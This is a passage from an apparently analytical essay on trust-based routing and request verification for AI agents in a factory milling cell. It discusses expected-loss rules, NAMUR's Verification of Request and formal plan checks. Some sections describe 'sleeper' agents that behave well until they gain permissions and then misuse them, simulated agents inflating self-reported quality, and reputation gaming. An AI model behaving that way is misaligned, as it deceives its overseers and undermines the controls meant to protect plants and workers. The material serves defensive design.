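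When the record was ambiguous, with half the eligible cases swapped, the memory lowered the accuracy of four of the five central models. Feng and colleagues say the memory correctly stored a history with no clear pattern. That seems right, but a plant often can't tell that its history lacks a clear pattern until the scores have already misled it.

Accuracy also rose steadily as the researchers revealed the correct answers for more tasks, from 5 percent to all of them. In the main tests, the system learned after each task whether each agent had been right, including those it hadn't chosen. The milling cell can't supply this feedback because only one feed rate can cut a given bracket.

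### Tests on robots

Studies that score working industrial agents are hard to find. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) comes close in its method, applying the Beta estimate to a robot that carried a tile past an obstacle. However, it estimated one participant's trust in the robot rather than the robot's reliability.

*Human-Robot Trust Integrated Task Allocation and Symbolic Motion planning* (2018) is closer to routing. Its method updated the trust in each of five robots during a job and reassigned the remaining tasks partway through, moving one from robot 3 to robot 2 and another from robot 1 to robot 5. This shows that changes in trust scores can redirect work, but not that the scores predict faults on a production line.

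A plant could gather that evidence itself with little effort by recording each agent's score before every job and later checking whether about 90 percent of jobs with a score near 0.9 succeeded. It could do this for months before using the scores to assign any work.

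## A routing rule that takes trust into account

A trust score estimates how likely an agent is to succeed, but an orchestrator also has to consider the agent's price and the cost of a failure. An agent that ruins one part in twenty may be a sensible choice for a cheap steel bracket but a bad one for a part that has already taken a week to machine.

A routing procedure that takes account of all this has seven steps:

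1. Class the task by how much a mistake could cost and whether anyone could undo it.
2. Exclude agents that lack the authority or the qualification to do it.
3. Estimate each remaining agent's chance of failure on this kind of task.
4. Choose the agent and the check on its work together.
5. Issue a grant for this task only.
6. Observe the result, using evidence that doesn't come from the agent.
7. Update the agent's record and, if necessary, revoke its grant.

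Ordinary code can do most of this. A language-model orchestrator can help classify incoming tasks, but conventional software should handle the arithmetic and permissions.

### Classing tasks by their consequences

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from three Google DeepMind researchers, lists eleven characteristics of a task that affect how one agent should hand it to another. They include how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can reverse it, and how easily someone can verify the result. A plant could start with a much shorter table (the classes and amounts here are invented):

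| Class | Example from the milling cell | Likely loss | Reversible? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Reordering jobs that haven't started | A few euros | Yes | Standing permission, occasional checks |
| Costly | Feed rate for a steel bracket | 100 euros | No | Agent with the lowest expected cost |
| Severe | Feed rate for a nearly finished mould | 50,000 euros | No | Lowest expected cost, usually with a check, and a short grant |
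| Dangerous | Moving the robot while someone is inside the guard | Injury | No | No agent may do it, whatever its score |

A task's reversibility can change within minutes. The scheduling agent can move a job down the queue without loss until the robot loads the blank, but once the tool has cut the metal, nobody can undo the cut. The orchestrator should therefore classify a task just before assigning it rather than when the order arrives.

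The DeepMind framework also uses these classes to decide how to respond when a task fails. If a reversible task fails, software can give it to another agent automatically. If an irreversible and critical task fails, the system should stop the work or call a person. The framework also lets short, low-risk tasks skip the whole procedure, because the overhead could exceed the value of the task.

When a task's result is hard to verify, the framework recommends splitting the task until someone can check the result of each piece. The orchestrator could split "choose a feed rate for the mould" into a proposal, a test cut on scrap metal and a measurement. It would then have evidence about the feed rate before the tool touches the mould.

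### Which agents may compete

Before it compares costs, the orchestrator removes every agent that isn't permitted to do the task or hasn't qualified for it, for example by passing a test on recorded titanium jobs. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) gives a sample rule for access to document processing. The agent must have a trust score above 0.8, a certificate for data processing and clearance for the data, and it must make the request within its authorised hours. It must meet all four conditions, so a score of 0.99 can't make up for a missing certificate.

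For feed rates in the milling cell, this step rules out the scheduling agent and leaves the process agent and the builder's agent. If no agent remains, the orchestrator should ask the operator rather than relax the requirements itself.

The orchestrator then estimates each remaining agent's chance of failure from its record on the same kind of task, for instance with the Beta estimate. Splitting the record by kind of task only helps if different agents are best at different kinds. Xia and Wang propose a test that needs only old logs. It compares the average result of the best overall agent with the average from using the best agent for each kind of task. On their main set of phone-app tasks, using the best agent for each kind raised the average score from 0.743 to 0.784, which they count as worthwhile. On a harder set, it raised the score by only 0.010.

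This test probably overstates the benefit of the split, because it uses the same results to pick the best agents and to measure them. A plant could pick the agents using one half of its log and measure them on the other. It would also need results from every agent on similar jobs, so it would have to run the agents on recorded jobs first.

### The expected-loss rule

For each agent that may compete, the orchestrator calculates

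expected cost = price + check cost + p(1 − q)L

and chooses the lowest. Here p is the probability that the agent fails, L is the loss if a failure reaches the machine, and q is the share of failures that the check catches. Without a check, q and the check cost are both zero.

Suppose the process agent charges 10 euros per job and fails 1 percent of the time, and the builder's agent charges 2 euros and fails 5 percent of the time. (All these numbers are invented. A failure here means a ruined part, not just a rough finish.)

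| Loss L | Process agent | Builder's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 11 | 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7 |
| 50,000 euros | 10 + 0.01 × 50,000 = 510 | 2 + 0.05 × 50,000 = 2,502 |

The builder's agent is the better choice for the bracket, even though it fails five times as often. The process agent is far better for the mould. The two cost the same when L is 200 euros, so for most jobs the plant only needs to know whether the loss would be above or below 200 euros.

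Expected cost rises in a straight line with p, so only the average estimate of p matters for a single job. An agent with an estimated failure rate of 5 percent has the same expected cost whether the estimate is based on 20 jobs or 2,000. The length of the record matters when the plant decides whether to give an agent more trial work, because the plant has more to learn about an agent with a short record.

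The rule leaves out some costs. When a check catches a failure, the machine still has to wait while an agent makes another proposal. Checks also reject some good proposals. If a check rejects one good proposal in ten and each of these rejections costs 20 euros of machine time, it adds about 2 euros to the average job. The plant should include this in the cost of the check.

### Choosing the agent and the check together

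Suppose a check costs 40 euros. It isn't worth buying for the bracket, where the whole expected cost is 7 euros. For the mould, the result depends on how many failures the check catches:

| Mould, L = 50,000 | No check | q = 90% | q = 99% | q = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process agent | 510 | 100 | 55 | 50.50 |
| Builder's agent | 2,502 | 292 | 67 | 44.50 |

An orchestrator that chose the agent first and the check second could go wrong here. With the check, the builder's agent beats the unchecked process agent once q exceeds about 81 percent. But the process agent can use the same check, and then it costs less still. The builder's agent wins only if

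2 + 40 + 2,500(1 − q) < 10 + 40 + 500(1 − q)

which means 2,000(1 − q) < 8, or q above 99.6 percent.

It would be hard to show that a check is this good. By the 3/n rule, the plant would need to see it catch about 750 failures without missing one. The builder's agent fails on 5 percent of jobs, so that would take about 15,000 jobs, unless the plant tested the check with deliberately bad proposals. The gain would also be small. Choosing the builder's agent saves 6 euros if q is 99.9 percent, but costs an extra 12 euros if q is 99 percent. The plant should therefore use the process agent with the check.

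The value of q can also differ between agents, especially if the check runs on the same language model as one of them, so the plant should measure q for each combination of agent and check.

### Why danger to people is a limit and not a price

In principle, the plant could include injuries in L. Suppose it valued a serious injury at 5 million euros and estimated the chance at one in a million per job. The expected loss would be 5 euros, so the rule would choose the more dangerous agent if it were 8 euros cheaper. At 75,000 jobs a year, that choice would carry about a 7 percent chance of a serious injury each year. (These numbers are invented too.)

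The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody knows. The plant would need about 3 million jobs without an injury to show that the chance is below one in a million. If the true figure is one in 100,000, the expected loss is 50 euros and the rule gives the wrong answer. The plant can correct a wrong estimate of scrap after a few weeks of results, but it can't correct its estimate of injuries in the same way without somebody getting hurt. The company also keeps the 8 euros while the person beside the machine bears the risk.

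No machine is perfectly safe, and governments put a price on small risks of death when they decide which roads to improve. A hard safety limit is compatible with this because it doesn't require zero risk. Engineers decide what risk is tolerable when they design the cell and its safety functions, and the routing rule must work within that decision. The orchestrator may trade money against scrap, but it may not change the safety limit for individual jobs because one agent is cheaper.

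Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, gives this idea a mathematical form. The system minimises a weighted sum of safety loss and inefficiency, and raises the weight on safety when conditions become riskier. A separate constraint requires the probability of a safe decision to be at least 1 − δ in every situation, however efficient the alternative. This is the right structure for a plant, but Sun's example value, δ = 0.05, would be much too loose, because a cell that made 300 decisions a day could make 15 unsafe ones and still comply. Sun also takes the definition of "safe" as given, and presents theorems and a plan for experiments but no experimental results yet.

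*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes similar "safety floors", meaning checks that agents can't skip on certain kinds of task, even to save time or money. It warns that without them, agents in a competitive market could drop expensive checks to undercut one another. Suppliers of factory agents could face the same pressure if plants chose them mainly on price.

### What a grant contains

Once the orchestrator has chosen an agent, it issues a grant, a permission that covers one task for a short time and that the plant can revoke. A grant to the builder's agent for one bracket might contain (invented values):

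- the agent's identity, and the company it acts for
- one permitted action, proposing a feed rate for the current job
- a permitted range of 650 to 850 millimetres per minute
- a request check on every proposal before it reaches the controller
- an end, when the robot unloads the bracket or after 10 minutes

Under this grant, the software would refuse the earlier proposal of 900 from the builder's agent without anyone having to judge whether it was wise. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) implements something similar as a signed credential. The human owner issues it to one agent, it expires at a fixed time, and the owner can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves.

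The DeepMind framework allows standing permissions for routine, reversible work and reserves short grants for high-stakes tasks. If an agent passes part of its task to another agent, it may pass on only the permissions that part needs. For example, the builder's agent might consult a tool-wear model from a third company, which would need permission to read the spindle load but not to propose a feed rate.

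A grant is only useful if software enforces it before the machine moves. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, describes "delegation contracts" that state an objective, a budget, a deadline and what should happen if the agent breaks the terms. The party that assigned the task checks the deadline and the budget when the result comes back, and an agent whose software doesn't understand contracts does the task as usual. This works for a written summary that used too many tokens, because the recipient can reject it, but a check after the task is done can't stop a bad feed rate from breaking a tool.

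Revocation has a similar limit on a machine, since it stops new requests but doesn't undo a command that the controller has already accepted. If the plant revokes a grant mid-cut, the feed rate stays where the agent set it. The grant should specify a fallback, such as returning to the last feed rate that produced a good part, and the controller should decide when it can safely make the change.

### Updating the record

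After the job, the orchestrator compares the result with evidence from another source, such as the inspection station, and updates the agent's record for that kind of task. It shouldn't count every failure against the agent's competence. Prakash divides failures into seven categories and gives each a standard response. For example, the system tries again after a network failure, picks another agent if the first lacked the capability, and refers a breach of contract to whoever can decide the case. A lost connection doesn't show how well the builder's agent understands steel, so it belongs in a separate record of availability.

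A serious failure should end the agent's grant at once, and the DeepMind framework would also cancel any permissions the agent has passed on to others. The orchestrator should respond more slowly to small changes in a score. If two agents have nearly equal expected costs, one bad bracket can make the orchestrator switch agents, and the next can make it switch back. The framework suggests waiting periods and slower updates to prevent this. It also counts the cost of switching, which is high in the middle of a cut.

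### Trust-Gated Capability Control

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how an agent's permissions could depend on trust. A plant would use this scheme alongside the expected-loss rule, because the scheme doesn't compare prices or choose among agents. It is meant to stop "sleepers", agents that cooperate until they have earned powerful permissions and then misuse them. The paper starts from a finding that trust between agents makes them more successful but also easier to exploit.

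The scheme divides trust in an agent into five layers, each with its own regular check. The checks in this table are invented examples for the milling cell.

| Layer | What it covers | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Whether the agent's claims are accurate and its confidence justified | Compare the finish it predicted with the inspection result |
| Behavioural | Whether it cooperates and pursues the goal it received | Compare its proposals with the stated goal |
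| Role | Whether it keeps to its own job | Count requests outside its task |
| Social | Whether it is accountable to the other agents | Compare its messages with the machine's log |
| Institutional | Whether it follows the plant's rules | Audit its approvals and records |

Each layer's score works like a Beta estimate with forgetting, except that a failure counts w times as much as a success. Suppose an agent passes a share r of its checks. Its score then settles around

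r / (r + w(1 − r))

With w = 3, the score of an agent that passes 90 percent of its checks settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and the score of one that passes 30 percent settles at about 0.13. The extra weight on failures makes the score fall faster than it rises.

The score T is no longer a probability of success, so the orchestrator would have to convert it back with r = wT / (1 − T + wT) before using it in the expected-loss rule. This turns 0.75 back into 0.9. Using 0.75 directly would give a failure rate of 25 percent, two and a half times the correct 10 percent.

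A low score in one layer also reduces the scores of the layers that depend on it. The scheme multiplies a dependent layer's score by 1 − c(1 − T), where T is the score of the layer it depends on and c is the strength of the dependence, from 0 to 1. If the epistemic score is 0.2, the behavioural score is 0.8 and c is 1, the behavioural score falls to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The scheme makes this reduction because good behaviour is of little use in an agent that is confidently wrong.

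The scheme then combines the five adjusted scores t(1) to t(5) into one composite score:

composite = (v(1) · t(1)^s + … + v(5) · t(5)^s)^(1/s)

The weights v add up to 1. The exponent s is negative (−6 in the paper's simulation), which pulls the composite towards the weakest layer's score. If four adjusted scores are 0.8 and one is 0.2, with equal weights, an ordinary average gives 0.68 but the composite is 0.26. The system also shifts weight towards whichever layer has caused the most harm recently.

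An agent receives a permission only if its composite score reaches the threshold for that permission and its score on each layer the permission requires reaches a separate threshold. The software repeats this test after every interaction and revokes the permission as soon as the agent fails it.

Nipu and colleagues tested the scheme by simulating one agent. For the first 80 steps it passed about 90 percent of the checks in every layer. Then its pass rate on epistemic checks dropped to 30 percent, while its behaviour stayed agreeable, with a pass rate of 93 percent. The composite score fell below the threshold of 0.55, and the software revoked the permission after 3.1 steps on average over 400 runs. A system that checked only behaviour would have let the agent keep the permission.

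### What the guarantee depends on

The central guarantee is that the composite score can never exceed the weakest layer's score multiplied by a slack factor. An agent with one badly compromised layer therefore can't hold any permission whose threshold is above that product, however good its other scores are. The proof is sound, and it doesn't rely on the dependence between layers, because the weak layer's score limits the composite by itself.

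The slack factor is the smallest weight raised to the power 1/s, so it grows as that weight shrinks. With five equal weights and s = −6, it is about 1.3. If the weakest layer has a weight of 0.001, the factor is about 3.2. With that weight, the example with four scores of 0.8 and one of 0.2 would have a composite of 0.61, and the agent would pass a threshold of 0.55 despite its failed layer.

Weights can become that small only if the learning rate is high. With the low rate used in the paper's proof, no weight can fall below about 0.18 over 100 interactions, but the weights then hardly adapt. A plant can avoid the problem by giving each important layer its own threshold, which the grant rule already allows.

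A more serious weakness is that the guarantee holds only if every layer has an informative check. The simulation met this condition because a program drew each check's result at random using the agent's actual pass rate, but a plant has to build its own checks. If the only epistemic check on the builder's agent is its own stated confidence, the score will stay high while the agent ruins parts. The checks must also come often enough. If the inspection station measures brackets only at the end of a batch of 40, the agent could spoil the whole batch before the score changes.

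The quick revocation is also less impressive than it looks, because the composite score was probably just above the threshold before the attack. With the paper's settings, three steps after the change would typically have lowered the epistemic score only from about 0.75 to about 0.68. That drop alone can't have lowered the composite by a larger proportion, so the composite probably started at about 0.6. An honest agent that failed two or three checks in a row might then lose its permission too. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often this would happen, and plant operators would want to know, because every false revocation can stop a machine.

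There doesn't appear to be a published trial of trust-based routing in a working factory. The nearest study is probably *Human-Robot Trust Integrated Task Allocation and Symbolic Motion planning*, which reassigned tasks among robots as trust in them changed. The DeepMind framework is a set of proposals that its authors didn't test.

### When every job goes to the same agent

The expected-loss rule sends every valuable job to the process agent, which could create a queue. This is less of a problem with software agents than with people or machines, because a plant can often run several copies of the same agent. The bottleneck is more likely to be the inspection station or the engineer who approves proposals, though it could also be the orchestrator. *Intelligent AI Delegation* compares a central orchestrator to a manager with too many staff and prefers decentralised markets, but a cell with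 four agents has little need for such a market.

A simple remedy is to add the cost of waiting to the rule. Suppose delay costs 120 euros an hour, or 2 euros a minute. For a job with L = 1,000 and no check, the process agent costs 20 euros and the builder's agent costs 52, so it is worth waiting up to 16 minutes for the process agent. For the mould with a 90 percent check, the difference is 192 euros, so it is worth waiting up to 96 minutes.

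*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) subtracts a penalty for workload from each agent's suitability score. In a simulation of 19 agents on 150 benchmark tasks, such as querying databases and doing household chores in a virtual home, choosing by capability alone succeeded on 89.1 percent of tasks. Adding reputation raised this to 90.4 percent, adding the workload penalty raised it to 90.9, and the full system with rewards and anomaly detection reached 93.3. Results varied by two or three points between repeated runs, so the half-point gain from the workload penalty could easily be chance, though the gain from the full system looks real. The penalty is also the same whether a mistake would cost 100 euros or 50,000. A rule in euros is better in this respect, because it can send a job elsewhere when a mistake would cost little and make it wait when a mistake would cost a lot.

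Once agents have limited capacity, the best agent for one job depends on which agents do the others. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* proves that finding the best overall allocation in its model is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This doesn't matter for a small cell, because ten jobs and two agents allow only 1,024 combinations, which a computer can quickly try.

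### Finding work for untried agents

Suppose a third supplier offers a feed-rate agent that also costs 2 euros but has no record. With a starting score of 0.5, its expected cost on a bracket is 2 + 50 = 52 euros, compared with 7 for the builder's agent. Since the two have the same price, the rule would choose the builder's agent at every value of L.

Choosing at random some of the time solves this, but the amount of randomness matters. Kumal and colleagues start every agent at a neutral score of 0.5 and draw the winner at random, with better odds for more suitable agents. Their formula makes the most suitable agent at most about 2.7 times as likely to win as the least suitable one, so in a cell with two agents, the worse one would still get at least 27 percent of the jobs. That share may be fine for benchmark tasks, but it would be far too high for jobs with moulds that cost 50,000 euros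 each.

The plant can instead reserve a small share of its cheap jobs for trials, say one bracket in 20, and only for agents that already have the authority and have done well on recorded jobs. The plant estimates that the first trial costs 45 euros more than using the builder's agent, and that the extra cost falls with each success. After 19 good brackets in a row, the new agent's estimated failure rate is 1/21, or 4.8 percent, and it beats the builder's agent without needing a reserved trial. This record covers only brackets, so the new agent would still need evidence from work similar to a mould before it could compete for one.

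### Gaming the rule

If a score determines who gets work, suppliers have a reason to manipulate it, and they can do so most easily when the orchestrator accepts what agents report about themselves. Prakash simulated ten agents, three of which exaggerated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. An orchestrator that relied on these reports always chose one of the three exaggerators, and the average quality of the work was 0.55, compared with 0.68 when choosing at random and 0.95 when choosing by true quality.

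However, believing the reports was worse than choosing at random in only ten of the 36 variations of the simulation, mostly where at least 30 percent of the agents exaggerated a lot. In a small test with real language models and ten tasks, believing the reports gave 8.9 points out of 10, while choosing at random and using verified scores each gave 9.3. Still, verified scores were never worse than self-reported ones, so a plant has little reason to put self-reported quality into p.

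Even when results are verified, an agent might gain undue trust by accepting only easy jobs, so the plant should record refusals. It should also follow Xia and Wang in not using evidence from other skills to rate an agent that has no record in the skill itself. To get around this rule, their attacker had to attempt the skill and fail, and then needed 64 easy successes to regain the top rank. After two failed attempts, 64 successes weren't enough.

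People can also game the rule by understating L. A production manager under pressure to cut costs could value a 250-euro job at 150 euros and get the cheaper agent. Splitting a job has the same effect. If the orchestrator divides work on the 50,000-euro mould into 300 cuts and values each at a three-hundredth of the total, every cut falls below the 200-euro line and goes to the builder's agent, although any one of them can ruin the whole mould. Engineers who don't answer for the cell's budget should therefore set the task classes, and L should always be the value of everything the next action could destroy.

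## Checking a request before it reaches the machine

A plant can use an agent it doesn't fully trust if separate software tests every request before it reaches the controller. The test doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at the request. A feed rate of 750 millimetres per minute has the same effect on a steel bracket whether it comes from a reliable model, an unreliable one or an attacker who has taken over the builder's server. But the plant has to write down which requests are acceptable, and when.

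Trust still matters within those limits. If the check allows any value from 650 to 850, a bad agent can pick the worst one for every bracket. The tool filter in the Munich experiment was a simple check of this kind, though it removed only physically impossible actions.

### Verification of Request

One of the best-documented schemes comes from the process industry, which makes chemicals, medicines and similar products. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in that industry, published the scheme, called Verification of Request, in March 2025 as recommendation NE 178. It is part of a larger design, described in NAMUR, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI's *MTP and NOA* (2021), that leaves a plant's existing control system alone and adds a second channel for data. Monitoring and optimisation programs read plant data through this channel, and one-way links stop them from sending anything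 back. To change a setting, a program has to go through Verification of Request, which puts it in much the same position as the builder's agent in the milling cell.

Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, put the whole procedure on one industrial computer and connected it to a modular laboratory plant. In one test, an administrator asked for the stirring motor in a module called HC10 to run at 700 revolutions per minute. The request went through six steps:

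1. **Authentication and authorisation.** The server checks who sent the request and whether the sender may make this kind of change. In the sample permissions, an operator called Alice may adjust HC10's flow rate but not its motor speed, so the same request from her stops here.
2. **Request verification.** The plant owner's rules test whether the request is complete. It needs a description, at least one parameter, a new value and a priority above zero.
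3. **Mapping.** The requester asks for a "motor speed configuration" and doesn't need the controller's internal names. The system looks up the variable and its limit, here at most 2,000 revolutions per minute. It refuses any kind of change that isn't on its list.
4. **Propagation.** The request waits in a queue, which the system sorts by priority.
5. **Acceptance.** The system reads the plant's current state. In the sample rules, a key member of staff must be present, and the equipment must be available, idle and free of warnings.
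6. **Mapping verification.** The system calculates the exact value that each variable would receive and compares it with the limit from step 3.

The software writes the new values only after these checks, and it writes all of them or none. If a request affects five variables and one value is out of range, all five stay as they were. Each step also sends feedback to the requester and records the result in a log.

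The plant's state can change while a request is in the queue, so the system reads the state after the request leaves the queue. This matters most for relative changes such as "30 percent faster", because the result depends on the motor's speed when the change is applied. The state can still change in the short time between the last reading and the write, so the controller has to guard against this with its own conditions.

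The acceptance rules involve a trade-off. In the milling cell, requiring the machine to be idle would stop the energy agent from lowering the power limit during a cut, but it would also stop the process agent from correcting a bad feed rate until the next bracket.

Zhao and colleagues ran eight test cases. The system carried out the valid request and refused six faulty ones, each for the right reason. The remaining case tested an empty queue rather than a request. These results show that the steps work in order, but the rules already covered every kind of fault tested. Zhao and colleagues say that industry has not yet fully put Verification of Request into practice, and that most practical work is proprietary.

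The system doesn't authenticate optimisers that run on the same computer, on the grounds that only the system's manager can install them there. This exemption would worry me more in a plant than in a laboratory, and a plant should probably change it. A language-model agent shouldn't be exempt, because its behaviour can change after installation.

According to a summary by the trade fair Valve World Expo, NE 178 describes feedback that informs the requester about a request's status without revealing internal information. In the acceptance test, the system's message revealed that key personnel were absent, which would be useful to an intruder. The plant could send a plain refusal and keep the reason in the log, but an honest agent would then find it harder to tell whether to correct the request or try again later.

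### A request to close the water supply

In *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, Pakala and Diedrich demonstrate the idea on a water tank with an inlet valve, an outlet valve and a level sensor. The controller opens the inlet and closes the outlet when the water is near the minimum level, and does the reverse near the maximum.

A monitoring program requests, for an external reason, that a water tank's inlet valve be closed permanently. A first server checks the program's identity and determines which valve it means. A second server, which the program can't contact directly, finds the valve's OPC UA variable and reads the water level. The request passes only if the level is above the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum, so that the tank still holds a reserve once the supply stops.

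Suppose the limits are 10 and 90 litres, so the midpoint is 50. The server accepts the request if the tank holds 62 litres but refuses it if the tank holds 45. The requester, its permissions and the wording are the same in both cases, so a check on authority alone would treat them alike.

The system approves closing both valves or neither, but it then closes them one after the other. Pakala and Diedrich assume that both commands work. If the outlet sticks open after the inlet has closed, the tank drains even though the request passed every check. A real plant would therefore also have to read back the valve positions and have a fallback ready.

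The demonstration follows a draft of NE 178. The journal version, *Modelling of the NAMUR NE 178 “Verification of Request” concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2025), also came out shortly before the final text. The main steps stayed the same, but Zhao and colleagues count a queue among the six steps of the published recommendation and criticise the Magdeburg model for omitting it. Valve World Expo lists only the other five, perhaps because a queue doesn't examine anything. Six is probably right, since Zhao belongs to the industry working group on Verification of Request. A tank that receives one request at a time doesn't need a queue anyway.

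The published text doesn't say how to implement each step. NAMUR also says its recommendations shouldn't be viewed as standards. Two plants could therefore both follow NE 178 but have very different rules about what an agent may do.

### Proving that a plan obeys its rules

A sequence of individually acceptable requests can still be dangerous, for instance if the robot reaches for a bracket while the tool is turning. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such dangers by checking the whole plan before the first task starts. A language model, GPT-5, splits an assembly job into tasks, assigns them to robots and lists which tasks must come before others. Conventional software then searches the plan for violations of safety rules.

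The software represents each robot as a finite automaton, which is a list of states (such as idle, picking or placing) and the events that lead from one state to the next. It combines these into a larger automaton for the plan, in which each state describes what all the robots are doing at once. It also represents each safety rule as a small automaton, with at least one state that means "violated". Each rule in the study either requires two events to happen in a particular order or forbids them from happening at the same time.

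Suppose a plan for the milling cell has three tasks: load, mill and unload. The language model correctly puts loading before both of the others but forgets that unloading has to wait for milling. (The example is invented.) The ordering rule is

(not "unloading starts") U ("milling finishes")

where U means "until". The search begins with nothing done and follows every event that the plan allows. After loading, the plan permits either milling or unloading to start. If unloading starts, the rule's automaton enters its violated state, so the software reports the rule and the events that led there. The language model can then repair the plan by making unloading wait for milling.

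If the search finds no violation, the software has proved that no order of events in the modelled plan breaks the rule. Simulating the plan once would test only one order. Two robots that each go through five independent events can interleave them in 252 ways, but these pass through only 36 joint states, so an exhaustive search is quick. A third such robot raises the number of states to 216, and as more are added the search soon takes a lot of computing time.

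Lim and colleagues ran three assembly scenarios for 20 trials each and allowed up to five repairs per trial. They compared the method with a language model that received the same rules in plain language but no checking.

| Robots / parts / rules | Rules met, model alone | Rules met, with checks and repairs | Average repairs tried | Average checking time | States searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
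| 2 / 3 / 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 1.8 | 0.10 s | 170 |
| 3 / 4 / 3 | 75.93% | 91.67% | 2.2 | 1.53 s | 1,378 |
| 4 / 6 / 4 | 50% | 86.25% | 3.9 | 25.46 s | 14,618 |

The improvement is large, although the 75.93 percent in the middle row fits 41 of 54 rule checks, which would mean 18 trials, not 20. The remaining violations were in plans that the language model hadn't repaired in time, rather than being failures of the search, and a plant could reject those plans. In the largest scenario, 11 of 80 rule checks still failed, so the plant would have had to reject between 3 and 11 of the 20 plans.

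A delay of 25 seconds is acceptable before a batch of 40 brackets, but not in the middle of a cut. The number of states grew 86-fold when the number of robots rose from two to four and the jobs became larger. The researchers suggest dividing bigger plants into subsystems and checking each one separately, though a rule that spans two subsystems would then need its own check.

### Four checks on the same request

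Formal search is one way to apply fixed rules. A plant can also simulate a request before executing it, have a second model review it, or ask a person. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Check | What it can catch | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Wrong requester, missing data, values outside limits, wrong plant state | Under a second for simple rules, plus any queue | Nobody wrote a rule for this case |
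| Simulation | Bad effects of values that are each within limits | Seconds to hours | The simulated machine differs from the real one |
| Second model | Requests that don't fit the job, even without a specific rule | Seconds | It makes the same mistake as the first model |
| Human approval | Problems that no sensor measures, or a goal that makes no sense | Minutes, or longer if nobody is there | The person approves out of habit |

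Suppose the energy agent asks to lower the power limit from 18 kilowatts to 14 while the mill is cutting at 800 millimetres per minute, which takes 15 kilowatts. (The numbers are invented.) A fixed rule that accepts any limit between 10 and 18 kilowatts would allow the request. A rule against lowering the limit during a cut would block it, but an engineer would have to think of that case beforehand.

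A simulation would predict that 14 kilowatts isn't enough. It could also show how to grant the request. The power a cut needs falls roughly in line with the feed rate, so at a feed rate of 700 the machine would need about 13.1 kilowatts, and the plant could slow the feed before lowering the limit. But if a worn tool adds 10 percent, the cut needs 14.4 kilowatts, and the machine stalls even though a simulation that assumes a sharp tool predicted it would run.

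Simulations also take work to maintain. Zhao and colleagues object that an earlier system, which tested requests on a digital twin (a simulation linked to the actual plant), needs a separate model for each case. This objection is strong for a workshop that makes something different every week, but much weaker for a line that makes the same part for five years.

A second language model could read the job, the request and the energy agent's reasons, and notice that nobody would want to cut the power at that moment. But a false statement that misled the requesting agent may mislead the reviewer too. The operator may have information that none of the software has, for example that the furnace won't be starting today after all.

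It makes sense to run the quickest checks first. Fixed rules can refuse most bad requests, so the plant can keep simulation for costly requests and human review for the few that benefit from a person's judgement.

### How carefully people approve requests

The clearest recent figures on routine approval come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running programs, has traditionally asked users for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

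Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 98 of every 100 commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 percent.

The blog Hyrax reports a test in which people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while an automated classifier stopped 937, or 89 percent. The human rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed flat.

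There are good reasons not to apply these percentages directly to a factory. Anthropic was explaining why it had made automated review the default in a product it sells, and an operator beside a turning spindle has more reason to be careful than somebody approving commands in a test. The catch rate also leaves out how often reviewers refuse safe commands, and a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous one. But the decline over a session seems likely in any job that involves approving hundreds of similar requests, such as 300 feed rates a day.

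Adding a tired person to an automated check may therefore achieve little. If their mistakes were independent, the classifier and the person together would miss 0.11 × 0.864, or about 9.5 percent, of dangerous commands, compared with 11 percent for the classifier alone. The real gain could be smaller, because a well-disguised command is likely to get past both. In the routing example, a 40-euro check that caught 13.6 percent of failures would lower the expected cost of using the process agent on the mould from 510 euros to only 482.

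People may do better when they review whole plans. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. Some of those rejections may not reflect care, because a user can reject a safe plan just to get a different one. Still, asking people fewer and larger questions seems sensible. The operator of the milling cell could approve a range of feed rates once for the whole batch instead of approving each proposal.

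A plant can measure how well its staff review requests by occasionally showing them a deliberately bad one that is not connected to the machine. It should also decide what happens when a reviewer is too busy to answer. Refusing the request is usually the right default, as long as the machine can safely continue with its current settings.

### Cases that the rules leave out

Every check covers only what is in its rules or its model of the plant. The sample rule for the stirring motor in Zhao and colleagues' system limits the speed to 2,000 revolutions per minute but sets no minimum, so a request for zero would pass even if the mixture sets solid when the stirring stops. The rule also doesn't limit how quickly the speed may change, so four successive requests for "30 percent faster" would each pass, taking the motor from 700 to 1,999.

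The sample rules also limit each variable separately, so they can't rule out a bad combination, such as a fast feed with a low power limit. To prevent this, the plant needs a rule that covers both settings.

Lim and colleagues state similar limits as assumptions. An expert must confirm that the formal rules match the intended ones, which matters because a language model helps translate them. The system must also be able to observe every event a rule mentions. Their method treats a robot's movement as a series of states, so it can prevent a collision only if someone has written a rule about the events that would lead to it.

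A good rule can also fail because its data is wrong. If the water tank's sensor is stuck at 62 litres while the tank holds 30, the request to close the inlet passes. Comparing the level with a flow meter's readings might catch the error, but a second check that reads the same sensor wouldn't.

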